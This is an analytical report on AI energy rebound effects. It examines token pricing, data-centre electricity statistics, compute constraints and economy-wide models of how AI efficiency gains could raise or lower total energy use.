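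Agents also make demand look more responsive to price than it is, because they mostly reread stored text, for which companies charge much less. Suppose a developer used to buy one million new tokens for $1. With an agent, the developer buys those and nine million stored tokens at 10 cents per million. The bill rises to $1.90 for ten million tokens, so use has grown tenfold and the average price has fallen by 81%. Dividing the logarithm of the change in use by that of the change in average price gives an elasticity of about 1.4 in size, even though neither the new nor the stored token price changed.

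Token use also rises for reasons that have little to do with price or useful work. Axios reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gave AI throwaway tasks to raise their rank. GitHub began charging for its coding assistant by use, so work that a flat fee used to cover now appears in customers' token bills. Pricing changes like this may help explain why Ramp found that businesses' total monthly AI spending only quadrupled in the year to February 2026, far less than the rise in token spending alone.

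Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and that the weekend share is not rising. People still seem to start or supervise most of the work, so the growth should not all be attributed to software running unattended. Agents could still account for much of it, because a single request to an agent can use so many tokens.

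The best case for high elasticity comes from Anthropic's sales. Tunguz points out that its revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Quarterly growth had jumped from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a typical task in November 2025. Lower prices alone could produce such fast revenue growth only if demand were very elastic. But the new model was also more capable, and some customers probably came for work that the previous one could not do at any price.

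### Cheap tokens and expensive chips

Token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Tunguz puts the increase in rents at 48% over a year and notes that CoreWeave, which rents out chips, raised prices by 30% to 50% when customers renewed their leases.

A company that pays 48% more per chip-hour and charges 43% less per token has to sell 2.6 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same ratio of revenue to chip rent. Part of that increase can come from better software, smaller models and reusing stored text instead of processing it again. The rest has to come out of profits. Phillips emphasizes this pressure on profits as OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices to compete for customers.

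OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the GPT-5.6 price cuts to efficiency gains passed on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) instead emphasises competition, including from cheap Chinese models. The reason for the cuts matters for energy use because a price cut that comes out of profits does not change the electricity used per token.

High chip rents are evidence that the chips are not idle for lack of customers. If efficiency had grown faster than demand, companies would need fewer chip-hours and rents would tend to fall. But rents can also rise because chips are scarce or borrowing is expensive, so they do not measure how many chips are in use or how much power those chips draw.

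### Why token counts are a poor guide to electricity

The electricity used per token varies widely, and prices give a rough idea of why. Demirer and colleagues explain that companies charge most for the tokens a model generates, because it has to produce them one at a time. Tokens in the user's request cost less because the chip can process them together, and stored tokens cost least because the chip skips most of the computation. Large models also do more computation per token than small ones.

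Token prices are too crude to convert directly into watt-hours. Among the businesses that Ramp tracked in April 2026, the average cost of a million tokens ranged from $0.07 for GPT-5-nano to $2.31 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and some of the 33-fold gap surely reflects old prices, profit margins and differences in how customers used the two models.

The table shows how much the mix of tokens can affect energy use. Its energy values are purely illustrative: one unit for a new token from a frontier model (one of the most capable available), 0.2 for a new token from a small model, and 0.1 for a stored token.

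| | New tokens, frontier model | New tokens, small model | Stored tokens | Total tokens | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After, mostly stored text | 50 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 80 |
| After, more frontier use | 150 | 30 | 120 | 300 | 168 |

Token use triples in both cases, so an elasticity estimated from token counts would be the same, but energy use falls by 20% in one case and rises by 68% in the other.

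Ramp found that frontier models' share of tokens rose in July 2026, then fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Ramp treats stored tokens as a sign of agent use, and reports that their share of use at Google is less than half their share at its competitors. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago. Estimating the electricity used would require knowing how many of those tokens were new and which models handled them.

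The discount on Luna could have raised or lowered energy use, depending on which jobs it attracted. If a developer sent Luna a job that would otherwise have gone to Sol, electricity use probably fell, because Luna is the smaller and faster model. If nobody would have paid for the job at the old price, all of its electricity was additional. OpenRouter counted both kinds of job as growth in Luna's tokens.

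## What data-centre electricity statistics can and cannot show

Data centres use more electricity each year even though AI is becoming more efficient. This could be backfire, but totals would also rise if people and firms were taking up AI for reasons other than efficiency. The published figures are useful for planning power supplies but measure rebound poorly, because they depend on assumptions about how heavily servers are used and rarely separate chatbots from other computing.

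### The latest totals

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024, when they used about 415. The agency expects the total to reach 950 by 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect this use to grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the 2026 total to about 302 terawatt-hours. Their central estimate for 2030 is 11.8% of the country's electricity, by which point data centres would account for a third of the growth in national demand since 2024.

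| Electricity use (terawatt-hours) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| US, Smith and colleagues | 192 | 234 | 649 (range 521–843) |

Other estimates differ widely, even for past years. The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates that American data centres used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, McCarthy reports for Canary Media. That is a third more than the Berkeley figure. It is also nearly 40% of the institute's world total, which implies a total of about 800 terawatt-hours, far above the IEA's 485. Different definitions of a data centre may explain part of the gap; Smith and colleagues, for example, leave out cryptocurrency mining.

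The forecasts in the table are also hard to reconcile. If both were right, electricity use by data centres outside the US would grow by only about 20% in five years, from 251 terawatt-hours to 301. In early 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to assumptions about future chip shipments. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that serves electric utilities, puts data centres' share of American electricity at 9% to 17% by 2030, 60% higher than in its previous scenarios.

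AI's share of data-centre electricity is harder to establish. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Use at all data centres grew by about 70 terawatt-hours that year, so if use at the others did not fall, the AI-focused ones used at most about 210 terawatt-hours, or 43% of the total. That figure excludes AI that runs in other data centres. Smith and colleagues' central estimate is that AI servers will use 55% of American data-centre electricity by 2030, not counting the electricity needed to cool them.

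Simple chatbot replies account for a small part of data-centre electricity use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional web searches worldwide, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Data-centre electricity use grew by that much about every three weeks in 2025. A complete switch from search to chatbots would therefore hardly show in the global total, whether or not it saved energy.

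### How researchers estimate the totals

Smith and colleagues did not add up meter readings. They estimated how many servers are running and how much power each draws:

electricity = servers × average power per server × 8,760 hours × overhead

The overhead covers cooling and power losses. Electricity use by storage and network equipment is calculated in a similar way. The number of servers comes from market researchers' shipment data and an assumption that AI servers last five years. These data change a lot between editions. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, while forecasts of revenue have risen, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips. The laboratory's previous report estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the new one implies about 168.

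Average power is even less certain. Companies need enough servers for the busiest hours, so servers that answer users' requests have spare capacity the rest of the time. On the advice of industry experts, Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 these servers will do only 20% of the work they could, but they found little measured data to check this. They also assume, based on measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory, that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power, though some experts thought the figure could be as high as 50%.

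Suppose a busy server draws its maximum power. At 20% for both figures, its average draw is 36% of the maximum:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

If both figures are 30%, the average is 51%. When Smith and colleagues tested that change in their full model, the 2030 total rose by 133 terawatt-hours with the same number of servers. That increase is more than two-thirds of the electricity all American data centres used in 2024. A rebound estimate based on these totals would depend heavily on the same assumptions.

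### Electricity as use multiplied by energy per use

Growth in electricity use can be split into two parts:

electricity = amount of use × energy per use

If use triples and energy per use halves, total electricity use rises by 50%. The same calculation works for AI chips if use is measured as computing capacity.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole had grown 2.6-fold.

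For chip efficiency, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides growth rates for the largest AI systems. Each year they contained 1.6 times as many chips, each chip was 1.6 times as fast, and the whole system needed twice the power. Performance therefore rose 2.56-fold for a doubling of power, so computation per unit of electricity rose 1.28-fold. Dividing the growth in capacity by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in power:

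2.6 / 1.28 = 2.03

| | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.6 times |
| Computation per unit of electricity | 1.28 times |
| Power needed to run all the chips | 2.0 times |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times |
| Power per unit of agent capacity | 0.44 times |

At these rates, the power needed to run the world's AI chips doubles in a year. Efficiency would have to improve 2.6-fold, rather than 1.28-fold, to keep that power flat. Power per unit of agent capacity still falls by more than half, so a company could truthfully advertise a large efficiency gain while using twice as much power.

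OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about threefold a year. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that computing power per watt rose by about a third annually. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI calculated the computing power from that capacity and the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably used.

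The result of 2.0 refers to the power chips would need if they all ran at full capacity, and actual electricity use can grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. At the same rate of efficiency improvement, the power needed would have risen 2.3-fold, yet the IEA found only a 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centres. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since a chip sold in November uses little electricity that year. Chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

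Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts. The estimate multiplies each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling, so it measures peak demand rather than actual consumption. Consumption would reach 263 terawatt-hours a year only if every chip ran at full power throughout.

Use can also be measured by the number of tasks. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, far faster than chips have improved, because software has improved too. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 and electricity use rose by 50%, the number of tasks would have grown 15-fold. But the tasks have also changed. Video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, so a much smaller rise in requests could have caused the same rise in electricity use.

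### Why a rising total does not prove backfire

Smith and colleagues conclude that growth in computing has more than offset the gains in hardware efficiency. This is true of the totals, but it is evidence of backfire only if the efficiency gains caused enough of that growth to outweigh the energy they saved.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. That year's efficiency gains caused backfire only if computing there would have grown by less than 50% without them. If computation per unit of electricity rose 1.28-fold, the same 50% rise in electricity use could reflect a rebound of about 133% or about 24%, depending on whether computing would have grown by 40% or 80% without the gains.

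The second case seems more likely, because AI was spreading for many reasons. The IEA reports that the main AI companies' active users tripled in a year and their revenue rose fivefold. Better models, curiosity and pressure from employers would have brought in many of those users even if chips had not improved. But companies might not have offered free chatbots to so many people if each reply still cost as much to produce as it did a few years ago. In that case, efficiency could have enabled much of the growth without any user seeing a price cut.

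Investment makes the totals even harder to interpret, because companies build data centres for customers they expect to have later. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by 75% in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast is more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027.

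Some of the electricity used today goes into training models that nobody can use yet, or into servers that don't have customers yet. The IEA expects the pace of data-centre construction to depend on investor confidence and borrowing conditions. If investors lost confidence, growth in electricity use could slow sharply even if users' response to cheaper tokens stayed the same.

### When power or chips run short

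More efficient chips can also fail to save electricity even when no one responds to a lower price. Suppose a data centre is using all of its 100-megawatt grid connection and has customers waiting. The operator switches to chips that use 20% less energy per token, then adds more of them until the site draws 100 megawatts again. The site can serve 25% more tokens but saves no electricity, so the rebound is 100%.

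A fixed limit also rules out backfire at that site, since the site cannot draw more than 100 megawatts. Once the limit loosens, efficiency could raise or lower electricity use, depending partly on the price elasticity of demand. Companies earn more revenue from a megawatt that produces more tokens, so they may pay for additional power plants. But they may also build less if they can serve their customers with fewer megawatts.

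If chips are scarce but power is not, a change that makes chips draw less power at the same speed saves electricity, because the operator has no spare chips to use the power saved. Software that gets more tokens from each chip saves no electricity while customers are waiting, because the chips stay busy. If money is the limit, cutting power use frees little of it, because electricity is a small share of the cost of running AI.

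A full data centre also changes how to count the electricity that chatbot use adds or saves. When the tenant uses a chatbot to write an extra letter to her council, the request takes capacity from another request or a training run, so it adds no electricity use until the company builds more capacity. Avoiding a web search likewise saves no electricity if the search company immediately uses the freed capacity for something else.

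There is good evidence that supplies were tight in 2026. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging as bottlenecks, with timescales of years. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Because of these bottlenecks, the IEA has kept its 2030 forecast close to last year's despite the investment boom.

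Some American data-centre developers have responded to slow grid connections by planning their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A private power station may not be faster than waiting for the grid, because turbines are scarce and reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

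Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers who blamed a lack of computing power for limits on their AI use. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, now counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt, because available power increasingly limits AI capacity.

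These facts show that power and equipment limited growth, but not that every data centre was full. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens Nvidia's latest chips could have generated at the end of 2025 running one large open model. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Length of each request (tokens) | Tokens generated per second |
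|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Worldwide traffic was around 5 billion tokens a second. The chips could have handled all of it at the two shorter lengths, but not at the longest, which is typical of some agent work. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely soon, because capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold.

The tenfold figure is weak evidence of a shortage. It comes mainly from tokens that Google and other companies had already processed, so they must have found enough capacity, perhaps by using smaller models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know the average size of the models that processed these tokens. Falling token prices are also evidence against a general shortage. OpenAI's price cuts in July risked a surge in use, which a company with no spare capacity would have wanted to avoid.

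The case for a rebound near 100% is also weaker if, as Smith and colleagues assume, inference servers mostly run well below capacity. If servers are full only at busy times, a software improvement still saves electricity at quiet times, unless the company fills those hours with training or other work that can wait. Some companies may do so. Smith and colleagues cite a news report in which Google claims "100% utilization" even for eight-year-old AI chips. Data centres as a whole use only about half the grid capacity they request, partly because they keep a reserve for breakdowns and maintenance.

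A rebound close to 100% is therefore plausible at sites that were short of power and had work waiting, especially those running agents. It is much less plausible for the whole industry over a year. An operator could check by recording a site's power draw before and after a software improvement. If the site drew the same power but served more tokens, extra use offset the saving.

### What companies do not publish

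The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it asks technology companies to report energy use more systematically. The most important missing data for measuring rebound and displacement are on how companies divide their electricity between uses.

| Missing figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training and inference, separately | How much growth comes from current use rather than preparation for future models |
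| Chatbots and other AI, separately | How much electricity chatbot use could add or save |
| Free, paid and automatic uses, separately | Whether growth comes from users' choices, lower prices or product design |
| How busy servers are, hour by hour | How much electricity one extra prompt adds |

Smith and colleagues had to rely on a market-research firm for the split between training and inference. They assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030. Without measured figures, nobody can tell whether a company's electricity use rose because customers sent more prompts or because the company trained a larger model.

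Chatbots use only part of the electricity that goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. Much of the rest may go to smaller developers, cloud customers and recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses posts for Instagram. In mid-2025, outside estimates divided Meta's AI computing about equally between recommendations and its most advanced models.

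Even within OpenAI, ordinary chat may use only a small part of the electricity. If ChatGPT handled a hypothetical three billion messages a day, and each used the 0.34 watt-hours that Sam Altman gave as the average, they would use about 1 gigawatt-hour a day. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity could use about 46 gigawatt-hours a day. Training, research, agents and spare capacity presumably account for much of the difference, but OpenAI has not published enough to show each one's share.

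Separate figures for automatic uses, such as the AI answers on Google's search pages, would help distinguish AI use that people choose from use that companies decide to add. Free and paid use also need separate figures, because only paying customers can respond directly to a lower price.

Hourly data would show whether average energy per prompt overstates the energy that one more prompt adds. Using Smith and colleagues' figures for 2030, and again assuming that a busy server draws its maximum power, idle time accounts for 44% of an inference server's electricity. On those assumptions, an extra prompt in a quiet hour adds less than half the average energy per prompt, because the server would be drawing idle power anyway. An extra prompt at the busiest time of day could have a larger long-run effect, because it may add to the need for another server.

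Publishing each data centre's total electricity use would fill few of these gaps, because one building can be used to train models, answer prompts and recommend videos. Companies would need to report electricity by type of use, along with the number of requests. Even then, the figures would not show how much electricity a company would have used without an efficiency improvement. The company could estimate this by introducing the improvement in some regions before others and comparing total electricity use, provided it did not move requests between the regions during the test.

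## Models of AI's effect on energy use across the economy

Data-centre statistics leave out any energy that AI saves or adds in offices, factories and freight. Published estimates differ even on whether these wider effects raise or lower energy use. In the most detailed model, AI raises US energy use by more than three times the electricity that US data centres used in 2023. The IEA, by contrast, estimates that AI could save about 3% of the world's energy by 2035. The difference depends largely on how much extra activity follows when AI makes work cheaper. Very little of the energy in either estimate is closely related to chatbots.

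### From jobs to energy

He and colleagues use scores that Eloundou and colleagues (2024) gave to 923 occupations in *GPTs are GPTs*. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, alone or with extra software, could help people do in half the time. He and colleagues assign each occupation to the sector where most of its work happens, which is either commercial buildings (such as offices, hospitals and schools), industry, or commercial transport (mainly freight). They then multiply each sector's energy use by the average score of its workers.

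The average score in commercial buildings is 62%, so 62% of their energy, or 4.2 quads (Q), counts as exposed to AI. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 terawatt-hours. Across the three sectors, 12.1 of 35.9 Q counts as exposed. These figures include electricity, gas, oil and other fuels.

He and colleagues next assume that AI reduces energy per unit of output by 10% to 55% for tasks it takes over completely and by 3% to 15% for tasks where it assists a worker. They then add a demand response, because cheaper output attracts more customers. They assume that activity grows by 30% to 100% for tasks AI takes over and by 2% to 20% for assisted tasks, and multiply that growth by a factor for how readily each sector's customers respond to lower costs. This factor is 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport.

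He and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and assumed full adoption, with firms using AI for every exposed task. The table shows the calculation using the median of each range, and its last row gives the published results.

| | Commercial buildings | Industry | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used (Q) | 6.8 | 18.9 | 10.2 |
| Exposed to AI (Q) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Fall in energy per unit of output | 15% | 17% | 21% |
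| Rise in activity | 12% | 55% | 67% |
| Change in exposed energy | −5% | +28% | +32% |
| Published result (Q) | −0.22 | +1.25 | +1.12 |

The published total is an increase of 2.16 Q, with 90% of the combinations between 0.52 and 4.12 Q. A stricter conversion of the older rebound figures gives a total of about 1.1 Q.

He and colleagues compare this increase with the 0.6 Q of electricity that American data centres used in 2023, and conclude that energy planners are watching the smaller part of the problem. But the increase assumes a future in which every exposed task uses AI, while the data-centre figure predates most of the AI boom. The Berkeley laboratory's central forecast for American data centres in 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or about 2.2 Q, which is as large as the whole increase in the model. The comparison also treats a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of diesel, although a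 gas-fired power station burns roughly two units of gas for each unit of electricity it produces.

### Why the model gives an increase

If activity did not increase, the efficiency gains in the table would save about 2.1 Q. With the demand response, energy use instead rises by about the same amount. The rebound is about 65% in commercial buildings and more than 250% in both industry and transport. Older estimates are far lower than the industry and transport figures, at perhaps 10% to 30% for cars and an average of 58% to 71% in studies of whole economies.

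He and colleagues state that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for these sectors, so they drew on research on older technologies. They calculate that a sector's energy use rises once its demand multiplier passes about 0.8. Their assumed range for commercial buildings lies entirely below that value, and their ranges for industry and transport lie entirely above it, so the assumptions largely determine whether each sector's energy use falls or rises.

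The next table shows what happens when all three sectors have the same multiplier and everything else stays at its median.

| Demand multiplier | Commercial buildings (Q) | Industry (Q) | Transport (Q) | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 for all | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.19 | +0.6 |
| 2.0 for all | +1.02 | +1.24 | +1.09 | +3.4 |
| 0.5 for commercial buildings, 2.0 for the others | −0.22 | +1.24 | +1.09 | +2.1 |

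Industry and transport use more energy in over 99% of the model's random combinations. He and colleagues note that these percentages describe the assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. They also report that energy use in both sectors still mostly increases when every range is doubled in width. This is a weak test of the multiplier, because doubling the width of a range from 1.5 to 2.5 around the same midpoint gives 1.0 to 3.0, which is still above 0.8.

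The multiplier for industry may also count the same response twice. The most likely growth in activity for tasks that AI takes over, 55%, is based partly on Saunders's estimate of the rebound in American manufacturing. The model then doubles this figure for industry because manufacturing responds strongly to lower costs, but Saunders's estimate should already include that response. For transport, the evidence includes a long-run rebound of about 32% for road travel, forecasts for self-driving cars, and a study of Uber and Lyft. Most of this evidence concerns passengers and may not apply to freight, because passengers may take extra trips for pleasure but shops order only what they can sell.

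There is a good argument that freight would respond more strongly than the older studies found. A driverless lorry saves the driver's wages as well as fuel, whereas a more efficient engine saves only fuel, so freight could become much cheaper and grow far more than the fuel saving alone would suggest. The increase would then come mostly from lower labour costs rather than energy efficiency. For activity to rise by 67%, the price of freight would still have to fall by 40%, assuming a price elasticity of demand of one.

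The total could also be too low because it leaves out entirely new services, such as on-demand driverless deliveries, and any growth in the energy use that the model does not count as exposed. He and his colleagues also estimate changes for each state, including increases of 0.43 Q in Texas and 0.04 Q in New York. They calculate these by applying the national rates to each state's jobs and energy use, so the state estimates are not a separate check on those rates.

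### Automated freight and factories are not chatbots

The exposure scores measure tasks that a language model can speed up. For a lorry driver, these are more likely to be delivery records and messages than driving. Halving the time spent on paperwork has little effect on the lorry's fuel use, yet the energy model treats about a third of transport energy as exposed. It then applies efficiency and demand figures that come partly from research on autonomous vehicles. He and colleagues acknowledge that treating some of these tasks as ones AI could take over completely is their own interpretation, not part of the original scores.

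Current use is far from full adoption. The researchers' measure of it, based on records of how people use Claude at work, covers 17% of tasks in commercial buildings but less than 1% in industry and transport. The share is higher for a few technical jobs, such as machine-tool programmers (12%) and gas plant operators (7%).

Multiplying the energy exposed to current use by the model's rates of change gives a rough estimate of the effect so far:

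| | Energy exposed to current use (Q) | Change at the model's rates (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1.14 | −0.06 |
| Industry | 0.19 | +0.05 |
| Transport | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| Total | 1.39 | +0.01 |

The net increase is about 3 terawatt-hours, which is effectively zero given the uncertainty. He and colleagues estimate 0.54 Q at a quarter of full adoption, but their estimate assumes AI spreads equally through all three sectors. So far AI has spread mainly through office work, where the model predicts a small saving.

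Even that office saving may overstate what chatbots save, because some of it comes from AI that controls heating and cooling. Another version of the model gives an office worker's tasks only 15% of the weight of tasks done by someone who operates machinery or drives. This lowers the exposed energy in commercial buildings from 4.2 Q to 1.2 Q, so the saving at the same 5% rate would be only about 0.06 Q. The total hardly changes, at 2.22 Q, because nearly all of it comes from factories and freight.

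### How much energy could AI applications save?

The IEA estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, compared with world final energy consumption of around 450 EJ. Industry accounts for 8 EJ of the saving, from uses such as adjusting production processes and detecting faulty products earlier. Road freight could save more than 1.5 EJ, according to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the agency's 2025 report. Another summary, *AI Uses Energy, AI Saves Energy*, puts the saving from better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning at 300 terawatt-hours, or about 1.1 EJ.

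The 2025 report projects that the resulting cut in emissions will equal around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035 (Axios, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, 2025). That is nearly five times the emissions it projects for data centres.

These figures are estimates of potential, not forecasts. The IEA starts from well-documented case studies and works out what would happen if whole industries adopted the same tools. Firms that agree to early trials may have better data and more to gain than the average firm, so other firms may not get the same results. The agency says that most successes so far are individual cases, and that energy companies see a shortage of digital skills as the biggest barrier to wider use.

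The IEA does not subtract rebound from the 13.5 EJ. It warns that savings could increase demand by making energy services cheaper, but treats this as an additional uncertainty. Its topic page on AI gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars.

If rebound were 58% to 71%, as in the older studies of whole economies, only about 4 to 6 EJ of the saving would remain. The IEA expects data centres to use 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, or 2.5 to 6.1 EJ, which could be about as large as the remaining saving. Those older averages are crude, but they show that the net saving may not be large even when the potential saving is several times data centres' electricity use.

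The IEA mostly agrees with He and colleagues that AI can reduce the energy needed for each unit of output. He and colleagues add a large demand response, which the IEA leaves out of its savings estimate. Including this response matters most in industries that sell fuel. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) cites industry analysis suggesting that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%. An oil company could use less energy per barrel but still increase overall energy use if cheaper production leads people to burn more oil. The paper offers no new estimate of how often this happens.

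Chatbots would contribute little to these potential savings. Many of the energy tools on the market use older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts when a building will need heating, and a building manager can install better heating controls without anyone there using a chatbot. The IEA notes that specialised models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general-purpose ones. Chatbot technology does help indirectly in some ways. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, has also improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and engineers increasingly use language models to search technical data.

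### Extra energy from economic growth

AI could also raise energy use by making the economy larger. The IEA used OECD estimates in which AI makes global GDP 1.3% to 3.8% higher than otherwise expected in 2035. It calculates that this would raise energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ).

The IEA expects energy demand to rise less than GDP because most of the growth would be in high-income countries and in knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, which use relatively little energy per dollar of output. The agency also stresses that energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than this growth will. Higher incomes might lead people to fly more, for instance, but also to replace a gas boiler sooner.

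The IEA advises against subtracting the potential 14 EJ of savings from the 6 to 19 EJ of extra demand, because the estimates differ in scope and certainty. They may also overlap, since a factory that saves energy becomes more productive, and that gain is part of what could raise GDP. The subtraction would give a range from a net saving of 8 EJ to an increase of 5 EJ, before counting data centres. The IEA's main energy scenarios include data centres but leave out both the savings and the effect of higher GDP.

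### The generalized Jevons paradox

*The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026), extends the Jevons paradox from a single resource, such as coal, to the whole world economy. They find that greater efficiency across the world economy has gone along with greater total use of energy and materials.

Oman and colleagues explain this partly by arguing that new technologies often increase demand for old ones. In the early twentieth century, British coal mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, about as much wood as the country had burned as fuel each year in the mid-eighteenth century, before coal supposedly replaced it. In the 1930s, making a car took around seven tonnes of coal. They also argue that efficient technologies spread into new products, as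 electric motors spread from factories to household appliances, and that companies, governments and banks direct investment towards profitable, energy-intensive industries.

Their main statistical evidence is a comparison of the world's GDP per tonne of greenhouse gas with its total emissions from 1900 to 2023. The two rose together, with an R² of 0.88, so a straight line accounts for 88% of the variation in emissions. They find similarly close relationships for water and nitrogen fertiliser.

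This pattern would appear even if efficiency had reduced emissions. Suppose GDP grows by 3% a year for 70 years while emissions grow by 2%, and that without efficiency gains emissions would also have grown by 3%. GDP rises about eightfold, emissions quadruple, and GDP per tonne of emissions doubles. Efficiency and emissions are almost perfectly correlated, yet emissions are half what they would have been without the efficiency gains. Oman and colleagues say in a footnote that spurious correlation is not a concern because they are not studying short-term movements around the trend, but shared long-term trends are what make this kind of correlation misleading.

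Some of their other evidence points against backfire. They cite a review by Labandeira and colleagues that puts the price elasticity of energy demand at 0.21 in the short run and 0.61 in the long run, and use these figures to argue that clean energy does not easily replace fossil fuels. Both figures are below one, which also makes backfire less likely through lower energy prices alone but does not rule it out through economic growth.

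Oman and colleagues call the paradox an empirical observation rather than an economic law, and acknowledge that the twentieth century's rapid growth in population and output may not happen again. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they write that higher efficiency "leads to" higher total use. Their warning about forecasts is sound, because a growing share of clean energy does not by itself reduce the amount of fossil fuel that people burn. But they mention AI only briefly, as a recent example of a technology that spreads and raises electricity demand, and do not estimate its rebound.

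### What specialists believe, and why

Specialists in AI's environmental effects take rebound seriously, but their concern is not a separate measurement of it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment published by the German Informatics Society, lists rebound among the ways AI could amplify environmental harm. Schön and colleagues want developers to assess these wider risks before releasing a model or building major infrastructure.

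The assessment draws on a review of existing research and six interviews, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste management. The first author chose which studies to include, without the fixed search rules of a systematic review. Schön and colleagues describe the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence, and say that their focus on risks may make the assessment seem pessimistic. The assessment helps identify how AI might raise energy use, but it cannot show how common or large rebound effects are, and six interviews are too few to establish what most experts think.

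A more informative survey would ask many specialists for numerical estimates, such as how much freight traffic would grow if driverless lorries cut costs by 20%. Researchers could later compare the answers with what happened.

### What a chatbot user could change

A tenant who uses a chatbot to write to her council could affect energy use elsewhere through the money or time she saves, or the extra work she does, even though she is not automating a factory or a lorry.

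If someone uses a chatbot to write a letter she would otherwise have paid a writer for, she can spend the fee on something else, but the writer loses that income and has less to spend. Total energy use could rise or fall, depending on what each of them buys, and the change is likely to be much smaller than her extra spending alone would suggest. For a larger increase, the writer would have to find other work, so that the economy produces more than before.

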